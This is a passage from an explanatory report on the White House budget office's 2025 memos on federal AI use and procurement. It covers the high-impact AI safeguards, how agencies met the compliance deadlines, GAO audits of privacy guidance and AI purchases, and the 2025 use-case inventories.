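# OMB memos M-25-21 and M-25-22 and how US federal agencies have complied with them

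## What the April 2025 memos replaced and what M-25-21 requires

M-25-21 and M-25-22, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on 3 April 2025, govern how US federal agencies use and buy artificial intelligence. OMB is the White House office that issues binding management instructions to the executive branch. M-25-21, which covers use, requires agencies to name officials, write plans and meet deadlines intended to speed up adoption. It also requires safeguards for AI that weighs heavily in decisions about people's rights, services or safety. M-25-22 covers purchasing. The two memos replaced M-24-10 and M-24-18, the Biden administration's memos on the same subjects.

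### The laws and orders behind the memos

The rules go back to Donald Trump's first term. In Executive Order 13960, issued in December 2020, Trump set out nine principles for federal AI, including lawfulness, accuracy and transparency, and ordered agencies to list their AI uses every year. Within weeks, Congress passed the AI in Government Act of 2020, which gave OMB 270 days to issue a memo on agency use of AI. Within 180 days of that memo, or of any update to it, every agency must publish either a plan for following it or a written determination that the agency does not use AI and does not expect to.

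The 270 days ran out in September 2021. More than two years later, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), still found no government-wide guidance. By then Congress had passed the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which made the yearly list a statutory requirement. The list is known as a use-case inventory, where a use case is one particular application of AI by an agency.

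OMB published a draft memo on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI. The draft received 208 written comments, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, signed the final memo, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. The memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply safeguards to AI that affects rights or safety. OMB issued M-24-18, on purchasing, later that year.

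Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. M-24-10 remained in effect because the repeal did not apply to actions that agencies had already taken under the order, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025). Three days after the repeal, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and prompted the revision that produced the two new memos.

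Little of this structure is required by statute. OMB must issue a memo and update it every two years, a duty that runs to 2036 if counted from March 2024. Agencies must publish their compliance plans. They must also keep public inventories, but Congress required this for only five years, so the duty ends in early 2028. Executive Order 13960 would still require a yearly inventory after that unless a president changes or revokes it. Until December 2027, OMB must also provide a way to align AI contracts with its guidance. These statutory duties continue under a new president. The 2020 Act also requires OMB to identify "best practices" for detecting and mitigating discrimination, but it doesn't require anyone to follow them. Chief AI Officers, governance boards, AI strategies and all the safeguards below exist in their current form because an OMB director wrote them into a memo, and a later director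 can remove them.

Agencies have to keep track of more than these two memos. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 government-wide AI requirements and ten executive-branch groups with a role in overseeing federal AI.

### Who must comply, and by when

OMB's current director, Russell Vought, signed M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memo is addressed to all executive departments and agencies, including independent regulators. Some duties fall only on the 24 largest departments and agencies, called the "CFO Act agencies" after the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990.

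The memo defines AI broadly, including machine learning and generative AI, however simple the system. The definition excludes software that only follows rules written by people. When AI is part of a larger computer system, the memo applies only to the AI function, which affects what an agency must switch off if it has to stop using the AI.

Several activities fall outside the memo altogether:

- AI working as a component of a national security system. Other policies govern these systems, and Trump has since added to them: DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported on a separate directive of June 2026.
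- Basic and applied research, unless its purpose is to develop a particular application for an agency's own use.
- Regulation of AI outside government, and the examination of an AI product because its provider is the target of an enforcement or national security action.
- The development of general metrics, methods and standards for testing AI.

The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are partly exempt. Neither has to publish an inventory or name its most important AI uses in a strategy. The intelligence agencies are also exempt from the safeguards, though OMB encourages them to follow these anyway. The Department of Defense is not, so a Pentagon tool that isn't part of a national security system, say one that screens civilian job applicants, is subject to the same safeguards as a tool at any other department.

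| Due | Who | Duty | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 | Every agency | Designate or retain a Chief AI Officer (CAIO) | M-25-21 |
| 2 July 2025 | CFO Act agencies | Convene an AI governance board | M-25-21 |
| 2 July 2025 | OMB | Convene the Chief AI Officer Council | M-25-21 |
| 30 September 2025 | CFO Act agencies | Publish an AI strategy | M-25-21 |
| 30 September 2025, then every two years until 2036 | Every agency | Publish a compliance plan, or a determination that it uses no covered AI | AI in Government Act |
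| 29 December 2025 | Every agency | Update internal policies on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy | M-25-21 |
| 29 December 2025 | Every agency | Write a policy on generative AI | M-25-21 |
| 3 April 2026 | Every agency except intelligence | Apply the safeguards to high-impact AI, or stop using it | M-25-21 |
| 3 April 2026 | Every agency except intelligence | Publish summaries of waivers and of decisions that a listed use is not high-impact | M-25-21 |
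| Yearly | Every agency except Defense and intelligence | Publish a use-case inventory | Advancing American AI Act (to early 2028); Executive Order 13960 |

The CAIO promotes AI across the agency and also oversees compliance with the safeguards, with the power to waive them. These two jobs can conflict. In a CFO Act agency, the CAIO is also vice-chair of the governance board, under a chair at deputy secretary level. The board must include people responsible for privacy, civil rights, budgets and IT.

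### Which uses count as high-impact

The safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI. A use case is high-impact when the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs; access to critical government resources or services; human health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; or strategic assets, such as classified information.

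M-25-21 does not define "principal basis", although whether an AI use counts as high-impact largely depends on that term. A tool can be high-impact whether or not a person reviews its output. But according to a footnote, AI can be part of a sensitive process without its output being a principal basis for the agency's decision. A tool that sorts files for an investigator could therefore be high-impact or not, depending on how much the investigator relies on it.

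OMB lists fifteen purposes that it presumes to be high-impact. Several concern physical danger: safety-critical functions of infrastructure, robots and vehicles that could injure people, weapons, hazardous chemicals, and equipment whose failure would endanger the public. The list also covers diagnosis, treatment and insurance decisions in health care, access to government buildings, enforcement of sanctions and export controls, and the blocking of protected speech. In law enforcement, it includes identifying suspects, forecasting crime, social media monitoring, facial recognition and parole decisions. The rest are risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry, biometric identification in public places, eligibility for benefits and detection of benefit fraud, federal hiring and firing, and translation that is legally binding or directly informs a decision. A use that is not on the list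 can still meet the definition of high-impact.

An agency can rebut the presumption by having "an appropriate agency official" send the CAIO written documentation that the use case does not meet the definition. The CAIO can overrule that finding at any time and must give it to OMB on request, and the agency must publish a summary with its justification. Under the memo's table of deadlines, which is stricter than its body, agencies must report such determinations directly to OMB. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI tools supporting applicant evaluation probably fall outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

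Vought's wording of the list is partly circular. The presumption applies to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision in one of the fifteen areas, but that is most of what the definition already requires. An official who thinks a tool is not a principal basis could conclude that the presumption never applied and that there is nothing to rebut in writing. Elsewhere, the memo calls for written documentation for any use case "in these categories", which supports a stricter reading. If agencies take the lenient reading, there will be no public record of some of the most borderline decisions.

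### The seven minimum practices

Once a use case is high-impact, the agency must apply seven "minimum risk management practices".

1. Pre-deployment testing. The agency tests the tool under conditions that reflect the real-world outcomes it expects, and prepares plans for mitigating the risks. Where a vendor keeps its code, model or data to itself, the agency has to test from the outside, by querying the service and studying what comes back, or by handing the vendor evaluation data and collecting the results.

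2. An AI impact assessment, in writing, before deployment. It covers the tool's purpose and its expected benefit compared with the existing process; the quality of the data, including any information about legally protected groups; the likely effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties; costs and savings; and a schedule for reassessment. Someone inside the agency who did not work on the tool reviews the assessment. A named official then signs to accept the risk. That official must receive the reviewer's comments but does not have to act on them, and the agency does not have to publish the assessment.

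3. Ongoing monitoring. Agencies test the tool and have people review it periodically, "where feasible", to catch declining performance, security problems and possible violations of privacy or civil rights law. Monitoring has to be able to detect changes in the system, in its data and in the setting where staff use it.

4. Training for the people who operate the tool, specific to that tool, so that they can interpret its output and manage its risks.

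5. Human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm when this is practicable. OMB leaves it to the agency to work out what is suitable.

6. Remedies and appeals. People affected by an AI-enabled decision get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. An agency may extend an appeals process it already has.

7. Feedback. End users and the public get a way to comment on the use case, where appropriate, and the agency uses the comments in its decisions about the AI.

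M-25-21 requires testing, the impact assessment and training without qualification. Its requirements for monitoring, fail-safes, appeals and feedback all include some version of "where feasible" or "when appropriate", and the agency itself judges what is feasible or appropriate.

### Pilots, waivers and termination

Pilot programs are exempt from the seven practices on four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, though OMB gives no number for either. The CAIO must certify it and keep a central record. When possible, people who interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable.

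A waiver excuses a specific AI application from one or more practices. Only the CAIO can grant one, after finding that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall or would create "an unacceptable impediment ...". The CAIO must put the finding in writing, base it on a risk assessment of that system in its context, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency publishes a summary.

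If a high-impact use case does not comply and has no waiver, the agency "must safely discontinue" the AI function. The agency must also discontinue a tool if it cannot properly mitigate the tool's risks.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency that pays benefits buys a machine-learning model that scores each claim for likely fraud. If the tool only flagged claims above a fixed amount, it would be following a human-written rule, and the memo would not apply. The memo lists detecting fraudulent use of government services among the purposes for which AI is presumed to be high-impact, so the next question is how the agency uses the score.

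If a high score freezes the payment automatically, the output is plainly a principal basis for an action that affects access to a benefit. If a high score only moves the claim up an investigator's queue, and the investigator then builds a case from the original records, an official could write to the CAIO that the tool is not high-impact. The harder case, and I suspect the common one in practice, is

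 an investigator who has the records but mostly goes along with the score. Human involvement does not exempt that tool, and the memo gives no threshold for how much reliance is too much.

If the agency accepts that the tool is high-impact, it tests the model before launch on past claims with known outcomes and counts how many honest claimants the model would have flagged. The impact assessment compares that error rate and the model's cost with those of the existing way of finding fraud. A colleague from outside the project reviews the assessment, and an official signs it. Caseworkers learn what a score does and does not show. The agency decides when a person must step in before a payment stops. A claimant who loses money can use the ordinary benefits appeal, which the agency extends to cover the model's part in the decision. After launch, the agency keeps checking for drift, for instance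 after a change in eligibility rules that makes old claims a poor guide to new ones.

The agency might instead start with a three-month pilot in one region. It would need the CAIO's certification, but could probably skip the opt-out, because suspects could use it to avoid the check. It might also seek a waiver from the feedback practice, arguing that public discussion would teach fraudsters how to avoid detection. The CAIO would have to show that following the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, not just cause inconvenience. If the agency had done none of this by 3 April 2026, it would have to turn off the scoring and process claims without it.

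### What changed from M-24-10

M-24-10 had two overlapping categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, with a common set of practices for both and an extra set for AI that affected rights. M-25-21 merges the categories. It also changes the test for the listed uses that are presumed to fall under the definition. M-24-10 already used the phrase "principal basis" in both definitions and in the instructions for applying them, but its presumption covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. This was a lower bar than the definitions set, so a tool could trigger the presumption first, and the agency then had to argue that the tool didn't meet the definition. M-25-21 uses "principal basis" in both the definition and the presumption.

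| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting the presumption | The CAIO alone, after a documented risk assessment; report to OMB within 30 days | An appropriate official, in writing to the CAIO |
| Independent review | A separate practice | Part of the impact assessment |
| Discrimination | Test for disparities between demographic groups and mitigate them | Describe data on protected groups when applicable; describe any planned mitigation |
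| Notice of an adverse decision | Required for rights-impacting AI | Dropped |
| Opting out in favor of a human | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Dropped, except in pilots when possible |
| Human review and appeal | Rights-impacting AI only | All high-impact AI, when appropriate |
| Public input | Consult affected communities (rights-impacting AI) | Offer a way to give feedback, where appropriate |
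| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt on four conditions |
| Extra time | Up to one year, from OMB | No extension procedure |
| Grounds for a waiver | Greater overall risk, or unacceptable impediment | The same |
| Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

M-25-21 drops two requirements that would have protected the benefit claimant. Under M-24-10, the agency had to tell people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them, and Young gave "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example. The agency also had to check whether the model performed worse for some demographic groups than for others. M-25-21 also drops the opt-out, but this would not affect the claimant because Young had already exempted tools used solely against fraud.

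M-25-21 dropped some uses from the presumption list, including election infrastructure, emotion detection, copying a person's likeness without consent, detecting student cheating, and child custody recommendations. It also dropped M-24-10's requirement that the Defense Department and other agencies report aggregate figures on AI uses they keep out of the public inventories. Other changes tightened the rules. The right to human review now extends to AI that affects safety, the impact assessment must include costs and a signature accepting the risk, and large agencies had 180 days to write a strategy, down from a year under M-24-10.

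Brookings argued that the two new memos reinforced Biden's structure rather than dismantling it. (Its commentary describes public disclosure of waivers as new, but M-24-10 already required it.) The administration presented the memos as a break. In the White House announcement, Lynne Parker of the Office of Science and Technology Policy promised that they would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions", and Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption largely on bureaucracy and outdated procurement. Brookings is more accurate about the administrative structure, since nearly all the officers, boards, plans, inventories and waivers remain. But most of what OMB removed was protection for individuals affected by a decision, which a comparison of administrative structures misses.

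Neither memo gave that individual any enforceable rights. Vought states in a footnote that M-25-21 "does not create rights or obligations for the public", and Young's memo has the same wording. A claimant whom the fraud model wrongly flags may have remedies under other laws, but cannot use the memo to demand an impact assessment or a human review. OMB enforces M-25-21 through accountability reviews, the inventories and requests for documents, while everyone else has to judge compliance from what the agencies publish. The memo sets no penalty for an agency that fails to comply.

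## Strategies, compliance plans and purchasing rules, June 2025 to spring 2026

Many agencies missed the 30 September 2025 deadline for AI strategies and compliance plans. That autumn, FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* found roughly 20 compliance plans and 14 strategies across 22 agencies, large and small. It found neither document for nine of the CFO Act agencies, and only a strategy for each of the Department of Agriculture and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

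NASA and the Justice Department mentioned the government shutdown when FedScoop asked about the missing documents. The shutdown can explain why nothing appeared in October, but it began on 1 October, a day after the deadline. Agencies had also been late before. *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* (Tobin-Miyaji, 2024), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, found that only about half of federal agencies had published the plans that M-24-10 required by September 2024.

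### Which large agencies published, and when

*Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (McMaster, 2025) set out the Interior Department's plan in September. The Department of Energy (2025) dated its page 1 October, one day after the deadline.

Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to government, has the fullest list, but its dates need some caution. It dates both documents from Commerce, State and Treasury to 30 September, and both from the Environmental Protection Agency to October. FedScoop, however, found documents for only about 15 CFO Act agencies, and none of these four is among the 13 it named. Its reporters therefore found no documents for at least two of the four. Perhaps those agencies dated their documents to the deadline and posted them later. Carahsoft also gives dates of December for the National Science Foundation and January 2026 for Veterans Affairs (VA), although FedScoop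 had already described both agencies' compliance plans.

| State of the record | CFO Act agencies |
|---|---|
| Strategy and compliance plan, both dated 30 September 2025 | Commerce, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, Interior, Labor, State, Treasury |
| Both, dated October 2025 | Energy (1 October), Transportation (3 October), Environmental Protection Agency |
| Compliance plan public in autumn 2025, exact date unclear | General Services Administration, National Science Foundation, Office of Personnel Management, Social Security Administration, Veterans Affairs |
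| Strategy public in autumn 2025; sources conflict on the compliance plan | Agriculture |
| Strategy only, autumn 2025 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Both, dated 4 December 2025 | Health and Human Services |
| Strategy only, dated January 2026 | Defense |
| At least one document missing in autumn 2025 | NASA |
| Both unfinished in April 2026 | Justice |
| Neither document listed | Education, Small Business Administration |

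The remaining CFO Act agency, the US Agency for International Development, had largely shut down by July 2025.

The Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War, told reporters in the autumn that it would post its documents later. In January it issued a strategy for military adoption of AI, built around seven priority projects (Department of War, 2026). According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy gives each major part of the department 30 days to name at least three follow-on projects, and lets the central AI office order the release of data to cleared users. The department may not have written the strategy in response to M-25-21. Carahsoft lists no accompanying compliance plan, so the public has little information on how the Pentagon will apply the memo's safeguards to AI outside national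 security systems.

The Department of Justice is the clearest failure to comply. Its *Chief Data Officer Annual Report* (2026), published in April, lists the AI strategy, the compliance plan and an interim AI policy as work still to complete. The department's last public AI strategy dates from 2020, and CDO Magazine's *OIG Flags US Justice Department's Outdated AI Strategy* (2024) reported that its inspector general had already complained that the strategy was outdated. The AI in Government Act requires the compliance plan, so Justice was more than six months late on a statutory duty as well as a White House instruction. It had not ignored M-25-21 altogether, because the same annual report describes work on its 2025 inventory. Its plan would have been one of the more useful ones to read, because Justice runs the FBI and the federal prisons, whose work covers several purposes presumed to be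 high-impact under M-25-21.

### What the plans commit to

Most of the published plans describe procedures. McMaster promised that Interior would use AI across its operations to automate processes and improve decisions, with "meaningful human oversight, intervention capabilities, and accountability". Interior also reported that its staff understood "AI" to mean different things, which had caused "skepticism and confusion". It promised training with examples from the department's own work.

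Transportation's plan is much more specific about who does what. A Safety, Rights, and Security Review Committee advises the chief data and AI officer on whether a use could significantly affect rights or safety, and reports its findings to the governance board. A mandatory database records the resulting determinations, along with waivers, risk mitigation plans and the inventory. A department-wide working group at Energy wrote a checklist for deciding whether a use is high-impact. Labor uses an impact assessment form, and Homeland Security (DHS) uses a risk framework it promised in its 2024 plan.

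These arrangements should make classification more consistent within each department, but probably not across departments. None of the procedures FedScoop describes includes a threshold for how heavily an official must rely on AI output before it becomes a principal basis for a decision, so Energy, with its checklist, and Transportation, with its committee, could classify similar tools differently. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Export-Import Bank and the Federal Housing Finance Agency avoided the problem for now by reporting no high-impact uses.

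Almost all the plans covered waivers, though the Securities and Exchange Commission said only that it "plans to develop a process". No agency reported having granted a waiver, but this is weak evidence of compliance because the safeguards were not due for another six months and agencies had little reason to seek waivers yet.

Several agencies, including Energy, the General Services Administration (GSA) and VA, reused earlier text about barriers to adoption. Energy complained in almost the same words as in 2024 about data quality and delays in getting AI services through FedRAMP, the government's security approval process for cloud products. Either the barriers hadn't changed in a year or agencies were updating the plans as a formality, and we can't tell which from the documents alone.

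### The internal policies due in December

M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish the generative AI policies and the updated IT and privacy policies due on 29 December 2025, so there is little public record of them. The law firm Ogletree noted late in 2025 that agencies were still working toward the deadline.

The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency (CSOSA), a small agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., met the deadline with nine days to spare. Its 11-page policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), cites M-25-21 and took effect on 20 December. The Justice Department was still working on an interim policy the following April, according to its own report.

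Agencies had little guidance for updating their privacy policies, and M-25-21 did not name the risks that the revised policies should cover. GAO examined this in a March 2026 audit of OMB's guidance. At a three-day virtual panel that GAO had convened in January 2025, 12 experts identified ten privacy risks from AI. Some involve what AI can infer, such as re-identifying people in anonymized data or combining scattered records into a profile that nobody consented to. Others arise when data stays in a system after collection or when an agency uses it for a new purpose.

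The panel also listed 13 challenges in protecting privacy. GAO set aside three that OMB could not reasonably address through guidance, then checked whether OMB's memos and its existing data and privacy guidance addressed the other ten. It found that OMB had fully addressed two, building staff skills and scaling up AI with privacy protections in place, and had partly addressed the other eight.

OMB's privacy guidance has some practical gaps. It doesn't explain how agencies can test high-impact AI before deployment without exposing the sensitive records used in the test. M-25-22 sets privacy terms for AI that agencies buy, but OMB has no equivalent rules or best practices for AI they build themselves. Agencies must publish privacy impact assessments for many IT systems, but OMB has not told them how to account for AI in those assessments. It also offers no metrics for privacy performance and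 no advice on making sure that people who interact with an agency's AI understand what they are consenting to.

GAO found that the guidance fully addressed two of ten challenges and partly addressed the other eight. "Eight of ten not fully addressed" sounds worse than this result because GAO counted a challenge as partly addressed if the guidance covered any aspect of it, so coverage of those eight ranges from nearly complete to barely started. The two "fully addressed" ratings are generous, since they rest largely on general encouragement to recruit technical staff and to fund privacy along with everything else. The audit compared texts and did not test how well any agency protected data.

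OMB gave GAO no comments. In a 2022 audit, privacy officials at 20 of the 24 CFO Act agencies told GAO that they struggled to apply privacy requirements to new technologies, and 13 of the 20 agencies blamed a lack of guidance or expertise. This is some evidence against an argument OMB could have made, that the Privacy Act and its own general privacy rules already apply to AI and that a detailed list would quickly become outdated.

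GAO recommended that OMB give examples of known privacy risks, and that it either issue guidance on the eight remaining challenges or help agencies share what they know, for instance through the Chief AI Officer Council. GAO listed both recommendations as open. Any help from OMB will come after agencies' deadline for revising their policies.

### Which purchases M-25-22 covers

Agencies buy much of their AI, so their ability to test and monitor a tool often depends on the contract. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) applies the purchasing rules to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that an agency renews or extends through an option after that date. An agency partway through a long contract can therefore keep the old terms until it next uses an option.

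M-25-22 does not cover the intelligence agencies or AI bought as a component of a national security system. It also exempts AI that a contractor happens to use while doing other work, such as a consultant who drafts a report with a chatbot. Agencies must still consider whether to require contractors to disclose such use.

The most consequential exemption comes from the Advancing American AI Act, which excludes "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded". Vought turned this into a two-part test, in which agencies ask whether the product is widely available to the public, as opposed to specialized or customized for government, and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. An ordinary word processor that suggests text or corrects spelling probably meets both conditions and is exempt. Word-processing software that people use mainly for its AI functions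 is probably not exempt, even if anyone can buy it. By the same reasoning, a subscription to a general-purpose chatbot is not exempt.

The test works less well when a product changes after purchase. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes a case in which GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance and the vendor included a customer-service chatbot that GSA had not asked for. M-25-22 suggests that agencies consider requiring vendors to give notice before adding AI features, but that advice applies to contracts for AI, so the contract for a product that was exempt at purchase may have no such clause.

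### What solicitations and contracts must contain

Before buying AI, an agency assembles a team from acquisition, IT, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, legal and other offices as the purchase requires. The team lists the likely risks, and the agency makes an initial judgment about whether the system will have high-impact uses. If it will, or is reasonably likely to during the contract, the agency must say so in the solicitation "when practicable". It must also tell vendors what documentation they will have to supply, including enough information to complete the AI impact assessment.

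A drafting error in M-25-22 could affect these early judgments. A footnote misstates the definition in M-25-21, describing the AI's output as "the primary basis" for a decision instead of "a principal basis". A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, so a contracting officer who relied on the footnote would flag fewer tools.

The contract itself must deal with several matters:

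- Ownership of data and intellectual property. The vendor may collect and keep agency data only when reasonably necessary for the contract. It may never use non-public agency data, or the system's outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent.
- Privacy, where the AI handles personal information. The agency's senior privacy official has to be involved from the planning stage.
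- Dependence on one vendor. Terms can include handing over knowledge to a successor, moving data and models to another system, rights to code written under the contract, and transparent pricing.
- Compliance with M-25-21's minimum practices for high-impact uses.
- Testing and monitoring. For independent evaluations, the agency must use its own data, which should resemble the data in live use and which the vendor should not be able to see. The vendor must give the agency enough access and time. If the agency lets the vendor run the tests instead, it must get results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

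The rule about hiding test data from vendors gives agencies a better estimate of a model's real error rate. If the benefits agency in the earlier example lets a vendor tune its fraud model on the same past claims the agency will use to test it, the model could score almost perfectly and still flag honest claimants in new cases.

Other provisions of M-25-22 are only recommendations. The memo encourages agencies to require that vendors meet a minimum performance level before deploying a new version, or return to the previous version if the new one falls short. Agencies should also decide in advance, where practicable, what would make them stop using a system. The memo sets a general policy of buying American AI but includes no quota or test.

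### Uneven deadlines and GSA's deliverables

Vought gave agencies 180 days, until 30 September 2025, to comply fully with M-25-22, but 270 days, until 29 December, to update the purchasing procedures under which officials review AI acquisitions and convene teams for them. For the three months in between, contracting officers had to follow the new rules even if their agency had not yet updated its procedures. The memo's summary table leaves out the 270-day deadline. Agencies also had 200 days to write down a standard process for data ownership and intellectual property.

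M-25-22 gave GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, two tasks. By 12 July 2025 it had to develop a plan for releasing public guides to AI procurement, though the memo set no date for the guides. By 20 October it had to build an online repository, open only to executive agencies, where buyers could share contract clauses, prices and advice. GAO referred to a "GSA-managed repository" in an April 2026 audit, and VA had told the auditors that it would set timeframes for uploading material. The audit gives no opening date for the repository and does not say whether GSA produced the plan for the guides.

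GSA was more visible for its deals with AI companies. By the autumn of 2025 it had signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI to offer their models to agencies for $1 or less over the following year, according to FedScoop. At least seven of the 20 compliance plans mentioned these deals, GSA itself or USAi, GSA's platform for trying out models. The low prices help agencies experiment, but they are in some tension with M-25-22, which treats exclusive discounts and similar incentives as a warning sign if they steer spending toward one vendor. Having deals with five companies reduces that risk, but an agency that comes to depend on one of them could still face a high bill when the offer ends.

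Other procurement policies changed after M-25-22 was issued, but they did not replace it. In July 2025, OMB told agencies to consolidate more of their purchasing through GSA, while officials were rewriting the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation. That month Trump also signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, and in December OMB issued M-26-04, on "unbiased AI principles". GAO listed M-26-04 as a separate memo and still measured agencies against M-25-22 in April 2026.

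### GAO's audit of AI purchases

For that audit, GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at Defense, DHS, GSA and VA, reading 44 contracts and agreements and interviewing the officials involved. It also interviewed officials at Commerce. The sample was not random. Its contracts date from September 2018 to February 2025, before M-25-22 was issued, so they can show whether the memo addresses real problems but not whether it has solved them.

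It mostly does address them. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, could not share a model's damage assessments with state and federal partners because they had not secured the data rights. Staff on Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to find potential targets in imagery, learned that they couldn't hold vendors to requirements that the early contracts hadn't defined. The Army rejected a proposal to license targeting software for a new combat vehicle because of its cost, about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million annually in total. All five agencies also reported trouble finding technical experts and working out how to test AI.

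In another FEMA case, officials wanted generative AI to help communities write disaster plans. A new contract would have taken too long, so they used an existing one, which limited the AI terms they could add. As a result, they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. M-25-22 now calls for regular testing, but OMB's push toward shared, ready-made contracts could leave more buyers in FEMA's position unless GSA builds the necessary terms into those contracts.

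GAO's main finding was that none of the four agencies systematically recorded what it learned. VA retired a tool for spotting signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey responses in January 2023, after deciding that it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify the cost. Nobody documented the lessons, although VA had several other AI acquisitions for suicide prevention. FEMA staff noticed that their damage-assessment model struggled to tell types of dwelling apart, and didn't record that either. FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months. (By February 2026, DHS had retired both FEMA tools.)

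Officials said their agencies' policies did not require them to collect lessons, which also left the agencies unprepared to contribute to GSA's repository. GAO recommended that each of the four agencies change its policies to require collecting lessons and sending them to the repository. All four agreed, and GAO initially listed the recommendations as open. DHS set a deadline of 31 July 2026, and VA set one of 1 August. GSA said it had a plan, while Defense agreed in one sentence and gave no date.

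## The 2025 inventories of federal AI use, published January to April 2026

The public depends on the yearly use-case inventories to learn what AI the agencies have. Agencies listed 3,611 use cases for 2025. Press reports put the growth over 2024 at either about 70% or 105%, but much of the increase comes from changes in what agencies reported, so neither figure is a good measure of how much more AI the government uses.

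### What agencies had to report

The rules come from OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, which split the inventory into individual entries and a consolidated report.

Agencies list most use cases individually, whether they built or bought the AI and whether it stands alone or is part of other software. They include use cases they are developing, piloting or operating, and list retired ones once more in the year after dropping them. When unsure, an agency "should err on the side of inclusion".

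Agencies can put twenty kinds of everyday AI use, such as drafting documents, transcribing meetings, writing code, sorting email and unlocking a phone by face, in the consolidated report instead of listing each use separately. For each kind, an agency only has to certify that it uses AI for that purpose, regardless of how many offices do so. OMB argued that a separate entry for every off-the-shelf tool would be impracticable. A high-impact use still needs its own entry. Some agencies gave more detail than required. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*, for example, includes estimated license counts for each category.

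Each entry has up to 23 fields covering the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, stage of development, vendor, training data, use of personal information, and any demographic variables in the model. Agencies answer nine more questions for each high-impact use in full deployment, on topics such as testing and appeals.

The 2025 form is shorter than the 2024 one. According to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*, OMB dropped the contract identifiers that had shown how agencies were buying AI, along with questions about computing resources and training documentation. For high-impact uses, agencies no longer report whether people receive notice, whether they can opt out, whether the tool can act without a human, or whether it performs much worse for some demographic groups. Several of these cuts match protections that M-25-21 removed. OMB added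 a question about the problem the AI is meant to solve and a prompt for the vendor's name.

Like M-25-21, the inventory exempts national security systems and most research. But agencies must still list a research project if its AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or if the agency has approved moving it into operations.

An agency can also withhold an entry, or some of its details, from the public version where the law allows. OMB ruled out several reasons for withholding, including avoiding embarrassment, hiding inefficiency or lawbreaking, and a tool being internal. But it did not require agencies to publish how many entries they withheld, so outsiders have little chance of checking whether agencies followed these rules.

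### A late and moving publication

OMB issued the first version of its instructions only within the government, on 27 June 2025, and the public learned of them because FedScoop obtained a copy. OMB had made its *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) public. The June version required agencies to submit their inventories by 4 November and publish them by 2 December. The first deadline fell during the 43-day government shutdown, and OMB moved the two deadlines to 22 December and 28 January 2026.

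FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* reported that only a handful of agencies had posted anything at first, including the Office of Personnel Management and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) gives an initial release date of 10 February, nearly two weeks late. The Small Business Administration (SBA) did not post its inventory until 12 March. OMB combined the agencies' lists on the code-sharing site GitHub in April.

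Agencies have kept editing their inventories. EPA's spreadsheet is now dated 4 May, while OMB last updated the combined list on 14 April. OMB encourages such updates, so the list's total of 3,611 may be out of date, and an agency's own page may no longer match the list.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of instructions or a deadline for the 2026 inventories, though the yearly requirement still applies. OMB may have written to agencies privately, as it did in June 2025, in which case outsiders cannot hold agencies to the deadline.

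### How much the lists really grew

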